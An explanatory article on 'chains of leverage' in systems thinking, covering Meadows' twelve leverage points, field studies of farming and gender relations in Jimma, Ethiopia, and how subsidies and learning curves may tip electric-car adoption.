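# Chains of leverage: how small changes to a complex system open or block deeper ones

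## Places to intervene in a system, from numbers to goals

A chain of leverage is a set of changes in a complex system, some superficial and some fundamental, that lead to or reinforce one another. The term comes from sustainability science, the study of how societies might live within environmental limits. It builds on the older idea of a leverage point, a place in a system where a small change can produce a large one. People who use the concept hold that a modest adjustment, say to a tax rate, can open the way to a change in the rules or purposes of the whole system. Sceptics of small steps fear that a modest fix relieves just enough discomfort to prevent the larger change. The disagreement arises in climate policy and, more recently, in the regulation of artificial intelligence.

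Much of the vocabulary comes from Donella Meadows, an American systems analyst and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer study of population, industry and resources. In her 1999 essay *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*, she ranked twelve kinds of intervention by how much they can change a system's behavior. The ranking depends on a few terms from systems analysis, which Meadows explained using a bathtub as an example.

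### Stocks, flows and feedback

The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that builds up or runs down over time. The tap supplies an inflow and the drain an outflow, and the stock changes at a rate equal to the difference:

change in stock per minute = inflow − outflow

If the tap delivers 12 litres a minute and the drain takes 10, the tub gains 2 litres a minute. Turning the tap down to 11 slows the rise but doesn't stop it. Meadows' political example is the national debt. The yearly deficit is the inflow and the debt is the stock, so a government that halves its deficit still ends the year owing more.

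Feedback occurs when the level of a stock affects its own flows. A bather who wants the water at a certain depth watches the level and closes the tap as the gap shrinks. This is balancing feedback (Meadows also calls it negative), and in its simplest form the net inflow equals k × (G − S), where S is the present level, G the level the bather wants and k the strength of the response. The net inflow is large when the water is far from the goal and zero when it gets there. If the tap responds a minute late, the delay makes the bather overshoot.

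Reinforcing feedback, or positive feedback, works the other way. Money in a savings account earns interest, which increases the balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. The net inflow is r × S, where r is the interest rate and S is the balance. At 7 percent a year, the balance doubles in about ten years. Debts and epidemics grow the same way, so "positive" doesn't mean "good".

The goal G is an invisible part of the bathtub system because it exists only in the bather's head. Meadows remarked that an extraterrestrial watching the tub fill and empty would need some time to work out that the system had a goal.

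### Twelve places, four groups

Meadows numbered her places from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Abson, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) groups them into four sets of three. The examples in the table below come from *Using a leverage points perspective to compare social-ecological systems* (Fischer, Abson and colleagues, 2022), which applies the scheme to farming landscapes in Australia, Romania and Ethiopia.

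| No. | Place to intervene | Example from a farming landscape | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers, such as taxes, subsidies and standards | Amount of artificial fertiliser in use | Parameters |
| 11 | Size of buffers | Livestock feed in store against a drought | Parameters |
| 10 | Structure of material stocks and flows | Run-off of nutrients from fields into streams | Parameters |
| 9 | Length of delays | Doomed trees that linger on newly cleared land | Feedbacks |
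| 8 | Strength of balancing feedbacks | A lake's capacity to absorb nutrients and stay clear | Feedbacks |
| 7 | Gain of reinforcing feedbacks | Poverty that speeds population growth, which deepens poverty | Feedbacks |
| 6 | Information flows | How knowledge of farming methods spreads | Design |
| 5 | Rules | Policies and regulations across several sectors | Design |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Farmers' ability to organise the use of a common pasture | Design |
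| 3 | Goals | Maximum exports, or national control over food | Intent |
| 2 | Paradigm from which the goals arise | Belief in high-input farming, or in ecological farming | Intent |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | A conscious move from a growth economy to a steady state | Intent |

Parameters and feedbacks are shallow places to intervene in a system, while design and intent are deep ones. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* (Ives, Abson and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with conservation. The share of land under protection is a parameter. Giving other species a right to persist would change the system's design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it would change its goal. An intervention's depth is separate from its size or severity, so even an 80 percent tax rate is a parameter.

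The groups differ in influence because the deeper ones limit what anyone can do at the shallower ones. According to Abson and colleagues, beliefs and values shape a system's design, the design determines which feedbacks exist and how strong they are, and together these set the range within which people can adjust the numbers. Fischer and colleagues give the example of the European Union's attempt to make its farm policy greener. They argue that parameter-level measures for biodiversity achieved little because the surrounding institutions favoured large-scale industrial farming, and those institutions were based on the conviction that agriculture exists to maximise output. Their own comparison of the three landscapes, which drew on more than 60 publications, is consistent with this, as it found similar output-driven goals in rich Australia and poor Ethiopia. The researchers were sorting findings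 from their own earlier studies by depth, and they admit that this sorting was partly subjective.

The table places information flows under design, so a rule that requires companies to publish something belongs there too, even though it can look like the mildest measure a government has because it bans and limits nothing. Such a rule changes who knows what, and therefore who can object, sue, invest elsewhere or vote differently. Meadows' example is the Toxic Release Inventory, a 1986 United States requirement that factories publicly report their releases of hazardous pollutants each year. It set no safe level and no fine for exceeding one, yet by 1990, she wrote, emissions had dropped 40 percent. That is a before-and-after figure from the companies' own reports, so it cannot show how much of the fall the disclosure caused. Still, it is a reason not to class a disclosure rule as shallow merely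 because it is cheap and easy to pass.

The label can also make an intervention seem more powerful than it is. A report that nobody reads counts as an addition to information flows but changes no one's behaviour, and the same is true of much research whose only recommendation is more research.

### Meadows' exception for numbers

Meadows thought that people give most of their attention to parameters, raising her estimate of the share from 90 to 95 to 99 percent, even though parameters offer little leverage. She compared elections to putting different hands on a tub's taps. The taps and pipes stay the same, so the tub behaves much as before. She granted that parameters matter a great deal to the people they directly affect, such as a family living on a benefit that the government cuts, but argued that changing them rarely alters the system's behaviour.

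The 99 percent figure was rhetorical, and later researchers tried to measure something close to it. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020) reviewed the academic literature on food and energy systems in *Leverage points for sustainability transformation*, which shares its main title with the 2017 paper. They screened 1,906 articles, kept 301 that examined or proposed a specific intervention, and assigned each intervention to one or more of the four groups. Parameters received 41 percent of the classifications, feedbacks 17 percent, design 37 percent and intent 5 percent.

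This spread looks much more even than Meadows supposed, but the largest part of the design share was information flows, mostly new knowledge, which Dorninger and colleagues call an almost natural bias among scientists. The review also covers what researchers study, so it isn't direct evidence of where ministries and parliaments put their time. It does provide firm evidence that goals and beliefs are neglected. The depth of the interventions studied also varied strongly with academic discipline. Engineers mostly studied parameters, while social and political researchers leaned towards design and intent. Few teams worked at both ends, so few could see whether a change at one end affected the other.

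Meadows had allowed for such an effect. She wrote that a parameter becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something further up the list. Her examples were interest rates and birth rates, which control the gain of reinforcing loops. A population with a death rate of 2 percent a year and a birth rate of 1.2 percent shrinks by 0.8 percent a year. Raising the birth rate by 0.6 points, to 1.8 percent, only slows the decline. Another increase of the same size, to 2.4 percent, takes the birth rate above the death rate, so the population grows, doubling about every 173 years.

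She added that such critical ranges are much rarer than people think. Most systems have evolved or been designed to stay well away from them. Anyone who defends a small measure because it might tip the system therefore has to show where the threshold lies and why the measure would reach it.

The exception has a second limit. Interest rates and birth rates act on place 7, the gain of reinforcing feedbacks, which is also shallow in the later grouping. Her examples show that a number can set off a feedback, but not whether the feedback can then alter rules or goals. That step matters to anyone hoping to reach deep change from a shallow start.

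### From an exception to a claim about interaction

Abson and colleagues suggested one way a shallow change could lead to a deeper one. Adjusting a parameter or a feedback may challenge how people think, and a change in how people think is a change of intent. Their example is a better public understanding of the effects of climate change. They identified the interaction between shallow and deep places to intervene as a crucial gap in researchers' knowledge.

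Fischer and Riechers (2019), in *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability*, gave the interaction between superficial and deeper interventions as one of four reasons for using the framework. They argued that relatively superficial interventions sometimes prepare the way for deeper changes, but at other times will not work unless the deeper change comes first. The greening of European farm policy would be an example of the second case. Rosengren (2021), in *Interlinkages between leverage points for strengthening adaptive capacity to climate change*, credits Fischer and Riechers with the phrase "chain of leverage" for a series of leverage points that enable one another. Riechers, Schaal-Lagodzinski and colleagues (2025), in *'Chains of leverage' as way to identify and foster transformative potential*, give the current definition, which adds that the elements of a chain may lie at different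 levels of government, from local to global. They also provide a four-step method for finding a chain.

Field evidence for such links is thin. *Leverage points for improving gender equality and human well-being in a smallholder farming context* (Manlosa, Schultner and colleagues, 2019) is a study of villages in southwestern Ethiopia after the state had changed formal institutions that affect gender. Visible gaps between men and women narrowed, for instance in who took part in public activities. This helped community norms to shift and, to a lesser degree, led people to reconsider what women are capable of. The middle of this sequence runs from shallow to deep, as the theory of chains predicts, but the sequence began with formal rules, which belong to design. The study is therefore better evidence that visible results can help a rule change alter people's beliefs than that a shallow measure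 can start the process on its own.

Rosengren interviewed people in northern Ghana about savings groups, microcredit, farm advice and other ways of coping with climate change, and found that action at one leverage point could hinder another as well as help it.

Fischer and Riechers state their claim about interaction in a way that is hard to refute, because almost any history would fit the idea that shallow change sometimes prepares the way for deep change and sometimes fails without deep change. The claim becomes useful once someone can predict which outcome will occur, and comparing two sharper predictions helps with this.

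### Opening and absorption

Suppose a government puts a small charge on fertiliser while its subsidies still reward farmers for maximum output. The charge is a parameter, the subsidy rules are part of the system's design, and the goal of maximum output is the system's intent.

If the charge opens the way to deeper change, it should make reform of the subsidies more likely. Officials who collect it learn how much fertiliser each farm uses, which they did not know before. Some farmers find that they can manage with less and stop fearing stricter rules, and firms that sell alternatives gain a reason to lobby for such rules. Support for subsidy reform would then rise after the charge, along with the state's capacity to carry it out, and regions with a charge would reform sooner than similar regions without one.

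The opposite prediction is absorption, in which the charge reduces the pressure, support or capacity for reform. The rivers become slightly cleaner and complaints fade. Ministers answer critics by pointing to the charge, and campaigners move on to other causes. Support for reform would then fall while most of the damage continued, and regions with a charge would reform later than comparable regions, or never. This counts as absorption only if the damage continues, because losing interest in further measures would be sensible if the charge had cleaned the rivers.

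A third outcome is easy to confuse with absorption. The subsidies may outweigh the charge, so that fertiliser use hardly changes and demand for reform stays the same. In that case the small measure fails but does not block reform.

The order of events does little to show which of these accounts is right. Governments usually try small measures before large ones, so a weak rule will precede most strong rules whether or not it helped bring them about. Comparing regions is better but can also mislead. A government that adopts a charge may already have been keener on reform than its neighbours, which would make the charge seem to have opened the way to reform. Or it may have adopted the charge to quiet demands for reform that had grown dangerous. If reform then came anyway, the charge would seem to have helped bring about a change it had delayed. Measuring support and capacity both before and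 after the charge would help distinguish these cases.

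## Tracing a chain of leverage in a real case

Riechers and colleagues demonstrate their method for finding chains of leverage on the food system of Jimma zone, an administrative area in southwestern Ethiopia with about three million inhabitants. Nearly 90 percent of them live in the countryside, where most households grow maize, teff (a small-grained cereal), wheat, barley or sorghum to eat. They sell coffee and khat, a shrub whose leaves people chew as a stimulant, for cash. The national government and the villagers both want more secure food supplies but try to achieve this in different ways.

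The method has four steps:

1. List the system's main elements and sort them by depth.
2. Place each element at its level of government and mark it as dominant, alternative or disruptive. An alternative element exists but lacks the power to shape the system as a whole.
3. Link the elements that support one another and see whether they form a chain.
4. Choose which elements or links to strengthen, weaken or add.

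Riechers and colleagues allow many kinds of evidence, including published studies, interviews, workshops and computer models. For Jimma, they relied on six years of earlier research in the area and gathered no new data. The earlier research included a survey of 150 households that some of the same researchers carried out in October and November 2018.

### Sorting the elements

Through a series of development plans, the national government aims to raise farm output, move farmers towards crops for sale and connect them to markets. To carry out the plans, it posted three advisers to each municipality, one each for crops, livestock and natural resources. It also divided each municipality's households into nested groups, the smallest of which, the shane, consists of five neighbouring households. The advisers work through these groups to promote fertiliser, herbicides and improved seed, and to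 monitor whether farmers use them.

Villagers had their own arrangements for working together long before the advisers came. Under Dado, households take turns working on each other's fields during the busy season. Dabo is help that nobody has to return, for instance with building a house. Under Diddaro, people with adjoining fields agree on what to plant and guard the crops together against wild animals.

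| Depth | National chain, built on productivity | Local chain, built on shared labour |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Higher output and more sales | Secure livelihoods, trust between neighbours, respect for custom |
| Design | Advisers, household groups, policies that favour cash crops | Dado, Dabo and Diddaro, with joint decisions about crops |
| Feedbacks | Intensive farming that makes other methods harder to return to | Good relations that help people adapt |
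| Parameters | Amounts of fertiliser, herbicide and improved seed | Timely sowing and harvesting, crops saved from animals |

The entries for feedbacks come from Fischer and colleagues, who compared three farming landscapes, including this one. The household survey offered little for that row because its researchers saw only indirect effects on feedbacks. Fischer and colleagues also reported few, with seven feedbacks among the 69 summary findings for their three landscapes. Feedbacks are the depth with the least evidence, which is a weakness for the whole idea because they link the elements that reinforce one another.

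In the second step, Riechers and colleagues placed each element at the highest level of government where it operates and judged how strongly it influences the system. They marked the national plans and their consequences as dominant, and the village customs as alternative. Political turmoil, one of the disruptive elements, interrupts lines of authority and makes rules harder to apply, but it can also leave some room for alternatives.

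### Linking them into two chains

In the third step, Riechers and colleagues found two coherent chains. In the national chain, the goal of higher output justifies the advisers, who spread the fertiliser and seed that raise output. In the local one, trust between neighbours makes shared labour possible, and sharing the work gets the crops in on time and maintains the trust. They concluded that the national chain overrides the local one and is slowly eroding it.

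The household survey is the best available check on this conclusion. Researchers randomly picked 25 households in each of six municipalities, using roofs visible on satellite images. They asked five questions about the last lean season, the months when stored food runs low. The questions ranged from worrying about having enough food to going to bed hungry. Each answer scored from 0 for "never" to 3 for "often", for a maximum total of 15. The average total was 9.7, close to the 10 a household would score by answering "sometimes" (three to ten times a month) to every question.

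Of the households, 51 percent thought their food supply had become more secure over the previous ten years, 34 percent thought it had become less secure, and 15 percent saw no change. Those who reported an improvement credited the advisers, fertiliser and better seed, but also cooperation among neighbours. Those who reported a decline blamed scarce land, depleted soil and population growth, along with the weakening of local customs and the cost of farm inputs that officials sometimes forced them to use.

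Respondents also explained how the government's measures had weakened the customs. The new household groups displaced Dado, Dabo and Diddaro in some places. The official groups are less useful than Diddaro for guarding crops because they bring together people with adjoining houses rather than adjoining fields. Membership was compulsory, and some respondents said the groups served political purposes, such as having neighbours spy on one another. Herbicides reduced the need for weeding, so people needed less help from their neighbours.

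The herbicide example shows how a shallow change can affect a deeper part of a system. The amount of herbicide is a parameter, while a custom of sharing labour belongs to the system's design. In this case, the technical change wore down the custom without anyone needing to abolish it.

The extent of the erosion is less clear. About a third of those who answered thought that Dado and Dabo had declined over ten years. But 60 percent of households took part in Diddaro, the most common of the three customs, and 46 percent of those who answered thought it was growing. One reason they gave was the rising cost of fertiliser, seed and chemicals, so the national programme seems to have pushed some farmers towards a custom it was supposedly eroding.

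Other work by the same research group suggests something similar. Fischer and colleagues rated the disappearance of local institutions as strongly present in their Romanian landscape but only weakly present in the Ethiopian one. For *Leveraging livelihoods for a food secure future*, a doctoral thesis on the same districts, Manlosa (2019) counted the problems farmers raised in a survey and interviews. Farmers mentioned wild animals 118 times, a lack of oxen 102 times, and the erosion of Diddaro twice. Counting complaints is a weak test, since farmers may blame baboons rather than the neighbours who no longer help chase them away. Still, the evidence as a whole suggests that only part of the chain declined, since two customs weakened for many households while a third held up or spread.

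There is also little proof that the customs make households better fed. Households that took part more often in Dado and Dabo tended to have more secure food supplies, with a rank correlation of 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that figure suggests that participation accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in households' ranks. Even this may overstate its effect, because families with more land and more workers were better able to take part and to feed themselves. However, Manlosa also reports that households that sold livestock to buy fertiliser or food tended to become poorer, while those that asked neighbours for help usually kept what they owned.

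### Choosing where to intervene

In the fourth step, Riechers and colleagues recommend strengthening the local chain, weakening the national one and dealing with whatever disrupts either. Strengthening the local chain would mean bringing local knowledge and customs into national policy and connecting them to parts of the national system that already support them. Weakening the national chain would mean taking apart or rebuilding the government's plans and the goal of ever higher output behind them, so that other arrangements could replace them. Reformers may want to reduce some disruptions and use others to weaken the national chain, so they would have to judge each one. If the local chain had lacked an element, such as a working institution, they would first have had to create it.

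Almost all of this advice concerns design or intent. It lists possible changes but not their order, so a reformer could not use it to decide whether to begin with fertiliser prices, the advisers' instructions or the national goal. Power is also an obstacle. In earlier interviews that Riechers and colleagues cite, most local people could name ways to weaken the dominant rules and goals, but many felt unable to act on them.

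The advice also assumes that the two chains are rivals. Riechers and colleagues leave open whether chains can coexist, and evidence from farms in the area suggests that these two partly can. According to *Livelihood strategies, capital assets, and food security in rural Southwest Ethiopia*, the published version of another chapter of Manlosa's thesis, the households that fared best grew a wide range of food crops and cash crops. Such a household may need both chains, following the national plans when it sells coffee and local practice when it grows its own maize.

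### A change of law and its consequences

Manlosa and colleagues studied relations between men and women in three municipalities in the same districts as the household survey. They held 30 interviews, plus ten group discussions attended by 44 men and 41 women, and asked what had changed over the previous ten years. Their study is closer than the food case to the common picture of a chain, in which one change leads to the next.

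The full account, in Manlosa's thesis, begins in 1991, when the Derg, a military regime, fell and a government that promoted women's rights took over. The new government required land certificates to include wives' names, reformed family law and encouraged women to attend public meetings and farm training. Women then began to take part in meetings, field work and trade, where they had rarely been seen before. Village rules also loosened. Women had not been free to hold more than 100 birr, about four US dollars, but now they could save and borrow. Residents estimated that the share of households where husbands and wives made decisions together had risen from about a quarter to about three-quarters in the ten years before the study. Some men also came to think that a woman could manage a farm or lead, though Manlosa describes such changes in attitude as tentative.

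The only shallow step in this sequence was the rise in the number of women at meetings and in the fields, since the law, the training and the village norms all belong to design. The sequence began before the law, because a government with different goals had to take power before it could pass one. Fischer and colleagues call this route an "intervention detour", in which reformers who cannot change a belief directly may change it through other levels. This detour started with the state's power to make rules, so it offers little guidance to people who lack that power.

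The closest thing to a shallow start was a practice one man described, in which officials invited equal numbers of men and women to meetings. The quota itself only set a number. It came with new laws and lessons on equality, so there is no way to tell what it would have achieved alone, though seeing women speak sensibly in public might have led men to doubt that women are incapable.

This also makes the step from behaviour to attitudes uncertain. Manlosa and colleagues plausibly argue that seeing women's competence gave their neighbours reason to reconsider their views. But when residents explained why attitudes had changed, they mostly pointed to government training, education and new knowledge. Training could have changed minds directly. In that case, women's attendance would be another result of the same campaign, not the link between the law and the new beliefs. Residents who had sat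 through lessons on equality also knew which answers officials approved of, which may have influenced what they told researchers. Comparing places where women attended meetings but nobody taught equality with places where both happened would help separate the explanations.

The land law achieved less than its depth might suggest. Families still passed land to sons unless a daughter went to court, and none had. Women in some of the poorest households did not know about the reform, and many of those households had no land to register. A law may change less than a well-attended meeting does if people do not know about the law or cannot afford to enforce it.

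The study also complicates the advice to weaken the national chain in the food system. Manlosa lists women's membership of the shane, a group of five households and the smallest of the government's household groups, among the gains because it gave them a place to share experiences. But respondents in the household survey complained that the government's household groups eroded trust. Both accounts may be accurate, since the same shane can make a woman less isolated while exposing her husband to an informer. If the groups were dismantled to protect Diddaro, women might lose some of what they have gained, and a map of the food system alone would not show that loss.

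### Two meanings of "chain"

"Chain" means different things in these two cases. In the gender study, a chain is a sequence in which an earlier change brings about a later one. *A Leverage Points Perspective on Sustainability* uses this sense when it proposes that superficial interventions may make deeper ones possible. In the food study, a chain is a set of elements that support one another at the same time. The 2025 definition fits this second sense because it requires elements at several depths to have a "synergistic impact" on each other, although Riechers and colleagues also write of changes that flow on from one another.

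Evidence that Jimma's advisers, fertiliser and production goals support one another does not show that any of them came first or caused the others to appear. It is evidence only of a chain in the second sense, in which the parts hold each other up like the stones of an arch. Showing a chain in the first sense, in which each change sets off the next like a row of dominoes, would take evidence of order and cause.

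The more strongly the parts of a dominant chain support one another, the less likely a small change to one of them is to last or lead to deeper changes. Suppose one municipality in Jimma cut its fertiliser targets and changed nothing else. Its advisers would still have instructions to raise output, and their superiors would still judge them by it, so the targets would probably rise again. Mutual support helps a reformer later, once several parts of an alternative chain are in place and can protect one another.

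The two senses also need different evidence. To establish a sequence, researchers need dates for each change and some idea of what happened where the first change never occurred. Establishing mutual support requires seeing whether the other elements weaken when one does. In Jimma, the herbicide example comes closest to such a test, since the need for shared labour fell and respondents reported that participation in Dado and Dabo fell with it.

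### What the method can establish

The maps depend heavily on the judgement of the people who draw them. Riechers and colleagues used their long experience of the region to decide how Jimma's elements were linked and how strong each link was. That experience is valuable, but two equally experienced teams could draw different maps, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

Even the depth of an element is open to dispute. REMASS's *Reconceptualizing the role of socioeconomic material stocks in the leverage points framework* (2025), a notice from a research project at BOKU University in Vienna, challenges the ranking of material stocks as shallow, on the grounds that they are deeply entrenched. Farm size in Jimma raises a similar doubt. Fischer and colleagues class small landholdings as a parameter, yet the size of a household's fields was strongly related to which crops it could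 combine, and therefore to how well it ate. The state owns all the land, so households with tiny plots have few ways to enlarge them unless the rules change.

Choosing which chain to favour involves values as well as facts. Riechers and colleagues suggest that the local chain may prove more sustainable and equitable in the long run. But local custom also passed land to sons and kept women away from public meetings. In the household survey, people generally thought that the government's reorganisation of farm advice had helped their food supply.

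The study also has no comparison case. Riechers and colleagues say they picked Jimma because its chains were coherent, which is reasonable for explaining a concept but cannot show how often such chains exist. The government divided every municipality into household groups, so the survey had no untouched villages for comparison. The researchers also surveyed people only once and relied on their memories of the previous decade, so it is hard to say whether Dado declined before the new groups arrived, after them, or for unrelated reasons, such as the shortage of land and oxen that respondents also mentioned. For now, the method is therefore more useful for stating a hypothesis clearly than for testing it.

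Some practitioners who advise organisations on large-scale change object to the lever metaphor. A lever moves a load in a known direction by a predictable amount. People who plan this way tend to expect an action to lead directly to its result, but a social system is already changing, and its response to one action alters what the next will do. The chain metaphor can encourage the same mistake, because pulling one link of a chain moves the next.

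The Jimma case supports the objection, because one policy pushed local cooperation in two directions at once. The farm inputs that officials promoted replaced some of the labour that neighbours used to share, but people also gave the cost of those inputs as one reason Diddaro grew. A single arrow on a map could not represent both effects, which is a good reason not to read such a map as a forecast. Claims about cause and effect can still be tested in a system like this if someone states in advance what should change, in which direction and by when.

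## How a change in a number can start a self-reinforcing process

Most subsidies change what people buy only while they last. But the sales generated by some subsidies make the product cheaper, and the lower price brings more sales. Meadows' exception for parameters covers this case, in which a number changes enough to start a reinforcing feedback. A temporary subsidy has a lasting effect if sales keep growing after it ends.

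### A learning curve with a threshold

Manufacturers tend to get better at making a product the more of it they make. They waste less material, build larger factories and improve the design. For many technologies, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, the total ever made, doubles. Economists call this relation a learning curve or experience curve. If a unit costs C₀ when cumulative output is W₀, its cost at output W is

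C = C₀ × (W / W₀)^(−b)

Each doubling lowers the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), the learning rate. For a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32.

Suppose a new technology has this learning rate and costs 100 per unit after its makers have produced 1,000 units. A rival product does the same job for 60, and buyers choose the cheaper one.

| Doublings | Cumulative output | Cost per unit | Difference from the rival |
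|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 40 dearer |
| 1 | 2,000 | 80 | 20 dearer |
| 2 | 4,000 | 64 | 4 dearer |
| 3 | 8,000 | 51.2 | 8.8 cheaper |

Without a subsidy nobody buys the new technology, so its cost stays at 100. If a government pays the difference, output doubles twice and the cost falls to 80, then 64. If the government stops paying then, buyers go back to the rival, which costs 60, and both sales and learning stop. If it keeps paying into the third doubling, the cost drops below 60 and people buy the new technology without help. Their purchases complete the third doubling and begin a fourth, which brings the cost to about 41.

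A threshold is a value at which a system starts to behave differently. Here it is a cost of 60, which the new technology reaches after about 2.3 doublings, or 4,900 units. If the subsidy exactly covers the difference on each unit, the government pays about 51,800 to reach the threshold, including about 50,100 by the end of the second doubling. If it stops the subsidy then, it saves 3 percent of the total but does not reach the threshold.

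### Size, duration and hysteresis

A temporary measure therefore has to be large enough and last long enough. A subsidy of 30 would lower the price only to 70, so nobody would buy, no matter how long it lasted. A subsidy of 40 would start the process but would fail if it ended after two doublings.

How long the subsidy must last depends on how fast output grows. In *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) estimate that the world's fleet of plug-in cars doubles about every 1.5 years. At that pace, three doublings take four and a half years. If each took five years, the subsidy would have to last more than a decade, probably through several elections.

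Hysteresis is the persistence of a state after its cause is gone. The term comes from the study of magnetised iron, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different sciences explain sudden change. A system with hysteresis changes state at one threshold and changes back at a different one. In the example, it took a subsidy of 40 to get the first buyers to switch to the new technology. After the third doubling, ending the subsidy doesn't bring them back to the rival. That would take a tax on the new technology of more than 8.8 per unit, or more than 19 after the fourth doubling.

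Shallow lakes are the standard natural example. Nutrients washed off farmland feed algae, which cloud the water and shade out the plants that had kept it clear. Reducing the run-off to its earlier level may not be enough to clear the water again, and managers may also have to remove sediment or change which animals live in the lake. But Krueger and colleagues also cite studies in which the amount of algae rose in proportion to nutrients, with no sign of two stable states, so even in this standard example each lake needs to be checked for hysteresis.

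### Who paid for cheap batteries

The costs of solar panels and electric cars have both fallen steeply as production has grown. Sharpe and Lenton (2021), in *Upward-scaling tipping cascades to meet climate goals*, report that solar costs fall by 28 percent with each doubling of global capacity, and wind costs by 15 percent. The battery matters most for electric cars, and its cost has fallen by more than 85 percent since 2010. Mercure and colleagues measured a learning rate (the cost reduction per doubling) of 15 to 21 percent. At 20 percent, an 85 percent fall corresponds to eight or nine doublings, or output growing more than 300-fold.

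Lower costs also raise output, so the curve does not prove that output caused the whole decline. The decline was also interrupted in 2022, when expensive lithium, nickel and cobalt pushed battery prices up for the first time in 12 years. Battery prices fell again in 2023.

Governments paid for much of the early output of electric cars. Norway's car taxes made most electric models cheaper to buy than similar petrol cars, and the United States offered buyers a tax credit. The European Union and China set emission or sales standards that pushed manufacturers to produce electric cars even if the cars were unprofitable. Governments also paid for most of the first charging stations. Countries where electric cars are now common generally started with between 0.5 and 1.5 charging points per electric car. The ratio later settled near 0.2, and in Norway private companies eventually built chargers without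 government help.

Besides falling cost, the example of neighbours also reinforces adoption. Krueger and colleagues describe a study of Californian households in which one additional rooftop solar installation raised the probability of another by nearly a percentage point. Neighbours could see that the panels worked, so they thought them less risky.

### When governments cut support

If the electric car market has passed its threshold, withdrawing government support should do little harm. Several governments have recently withdrawn or reduced their support. The figures below are from the International Energy Agency's yearly survey, *Global EV Outlook 2026*, and include plug-in hybrids.

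| Country | Change in support | Sales of electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Removed its Clean Car Discount | Fell 70 percent in 2024, stable in 2025 |
| Canada | Ended a rebate of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in early 2025 | Fell from 17 to 11 percent of new cars |
| United States | Ended its tax credits after September 2025 | Down 45 percent in the last quarter of 2025 on a year earlier |
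| Türkiye | Raised the tax on some battery cars from 10 to 25 percent in July 2025 | Dipped for a few months, then regained June's level in December |
| China | Paused trade-in payments in several cities in July 2025 | Down 10 percent on June, but nearly 55 percent of new cars over the year |

The American tax credit was worth $7,500 on a new electric car, as Rubin reported in *One year after the end of the EV tax credit* (2026). Many people hurried to buy before it expired, which raised sales beforehand and lowered them afterwards. Congress had also abolished the fines for manufacturers that missed fuel economy standards. A year later the market was recovering. According to Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026), electric cars made up 6.4 percent of new sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5.8 percent in the second. The share had been more than 10 percent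 in the third quarter of 2025, but buyers were then rushing to use the credit, so comparing the two years overstates how much demand it had been sustaining.

In the worked example, all buyers switch at the same price, so sales either continue or stop completely. Real buyers switch at different prices. Someone with a long commute and a charger at home may save money with an electric car even without the credit, while someone who parks on the street may not. When a subsidy ends, the buyers who needed it stop buying and the rest continue, which fits what happened in the United States.

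China and Türkiye look more resilient, but neither removed much of its support. China's scheme paid 20,000 yuan towards an electric car and 15,000 towards a conventional one, so the pause removed an advantage of only 5,000 yuan, or about $700. Türkiye's higher rate was still well below the 45 to 80 percent it charges on conventional cars. Norway will provide a stricter test in 2028, when it plans to finish phasing out its tax exemption for battery cars. About 97 percent of new cars sold there in 2025 were electric.

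These countries all benefit from the same learning because battery makers sell worldwide. China bought more than 13 million of the 20 million electric cars sold in 2025. New Zealanders' return to petrol did not make batteries more expensive, and anyone there who buys an electric car later will benefit from what manufacturers learned elsewhere in the meantime. A national market can therefore slip back while costs keep falling worldwide. This also tempts each government to let others pay, and if all of them stopped paying too early, the result would be the same as in the worked example after two doublings.

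### Testing for a tipping point

Many researchers call the threshold in such a process a tipping point, and a "positive" one if they welcome the change. Krueger and colleagues cite one definition that allows gradual change and another that requires feedback, a threshold and persistence. Mercure and colleagues define a tipping point for electric cars as the moment when a country's fleet begins moving towards electric dominance without further intervention or changes in policy.

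To find out whether this moment had come, they tracked 2,452 car models between 2016 and 2023. They looked for four signs: a rapid shift in market share, falling costs with price parity in sight, a growing choice of electric models while the choice of petrol and diesel models stopped growing, and a loss of resilience in petrol and diesel sales.

Mercure and colleagues used an idea from climate science and ecology to look for signs of an approaching tipping point. A stable system recovers quickly from small disturbances. As it nears a tipping point it recovers more slowly, so its fluctuations grow and each month's deviation from the trend looks more like the previous month's. They found both signs in the market share of petrol and diesel cars before 2020 in China and in the combined market of Germany, France and the United Kingdom. They found no consistent signal in the American data.

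Their simulations support this, with electric cars coming to dominate by 2050 under current policies in Europe and China, though not in the United States or India. But the researchers built their baseline to extend the trends already visible in each market, so the simulations are a less independent check than they appear.

Later events cast some doubt on the European result. Electric car sales there largely stagnated after 2022, then rose by more than 30 percent in 2025. The IEA attributes the rise within the European Union to stricter emission standards that took effect that year. If sales grow only when regulations tighten, the market still depends on intervention. The 2026 figures will also be hard to interpret, because war in the Middle East has made fuel prices volatile. The IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) links the second quarter's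 surge in sales to that crisis.

The shape of the growth also doesn't show whether adoption passed a tipping point. *Exponential adoption of battery electric cars* found that the early spread of these cars was exponential, as expected from a reinforcing feedback. Since 2021, however, worldwide sales of all plug-in cars have risen by about 3.5 million every year, so the percentage growth has been shrinking. Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, whose middle section is nearly straight. Steady increases are therefore as compatible with a tipping point as with governments adding a little more support each year.

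There is strong evidence of a reinforcing feedback between output and cost, but much weaker evidence that this feedback could now sustain the change alone, even in Europe.

### From one tipping point to a larger one

Sharpe and Lenton proposed that crossing one tipping point can raise the chance of crossing another at a larger scale. They call this an upward-scaling tipping cascade. The larger scale may be a wider area, a more permanent change, or a bigger system, such as a whole economy rather than one industry.

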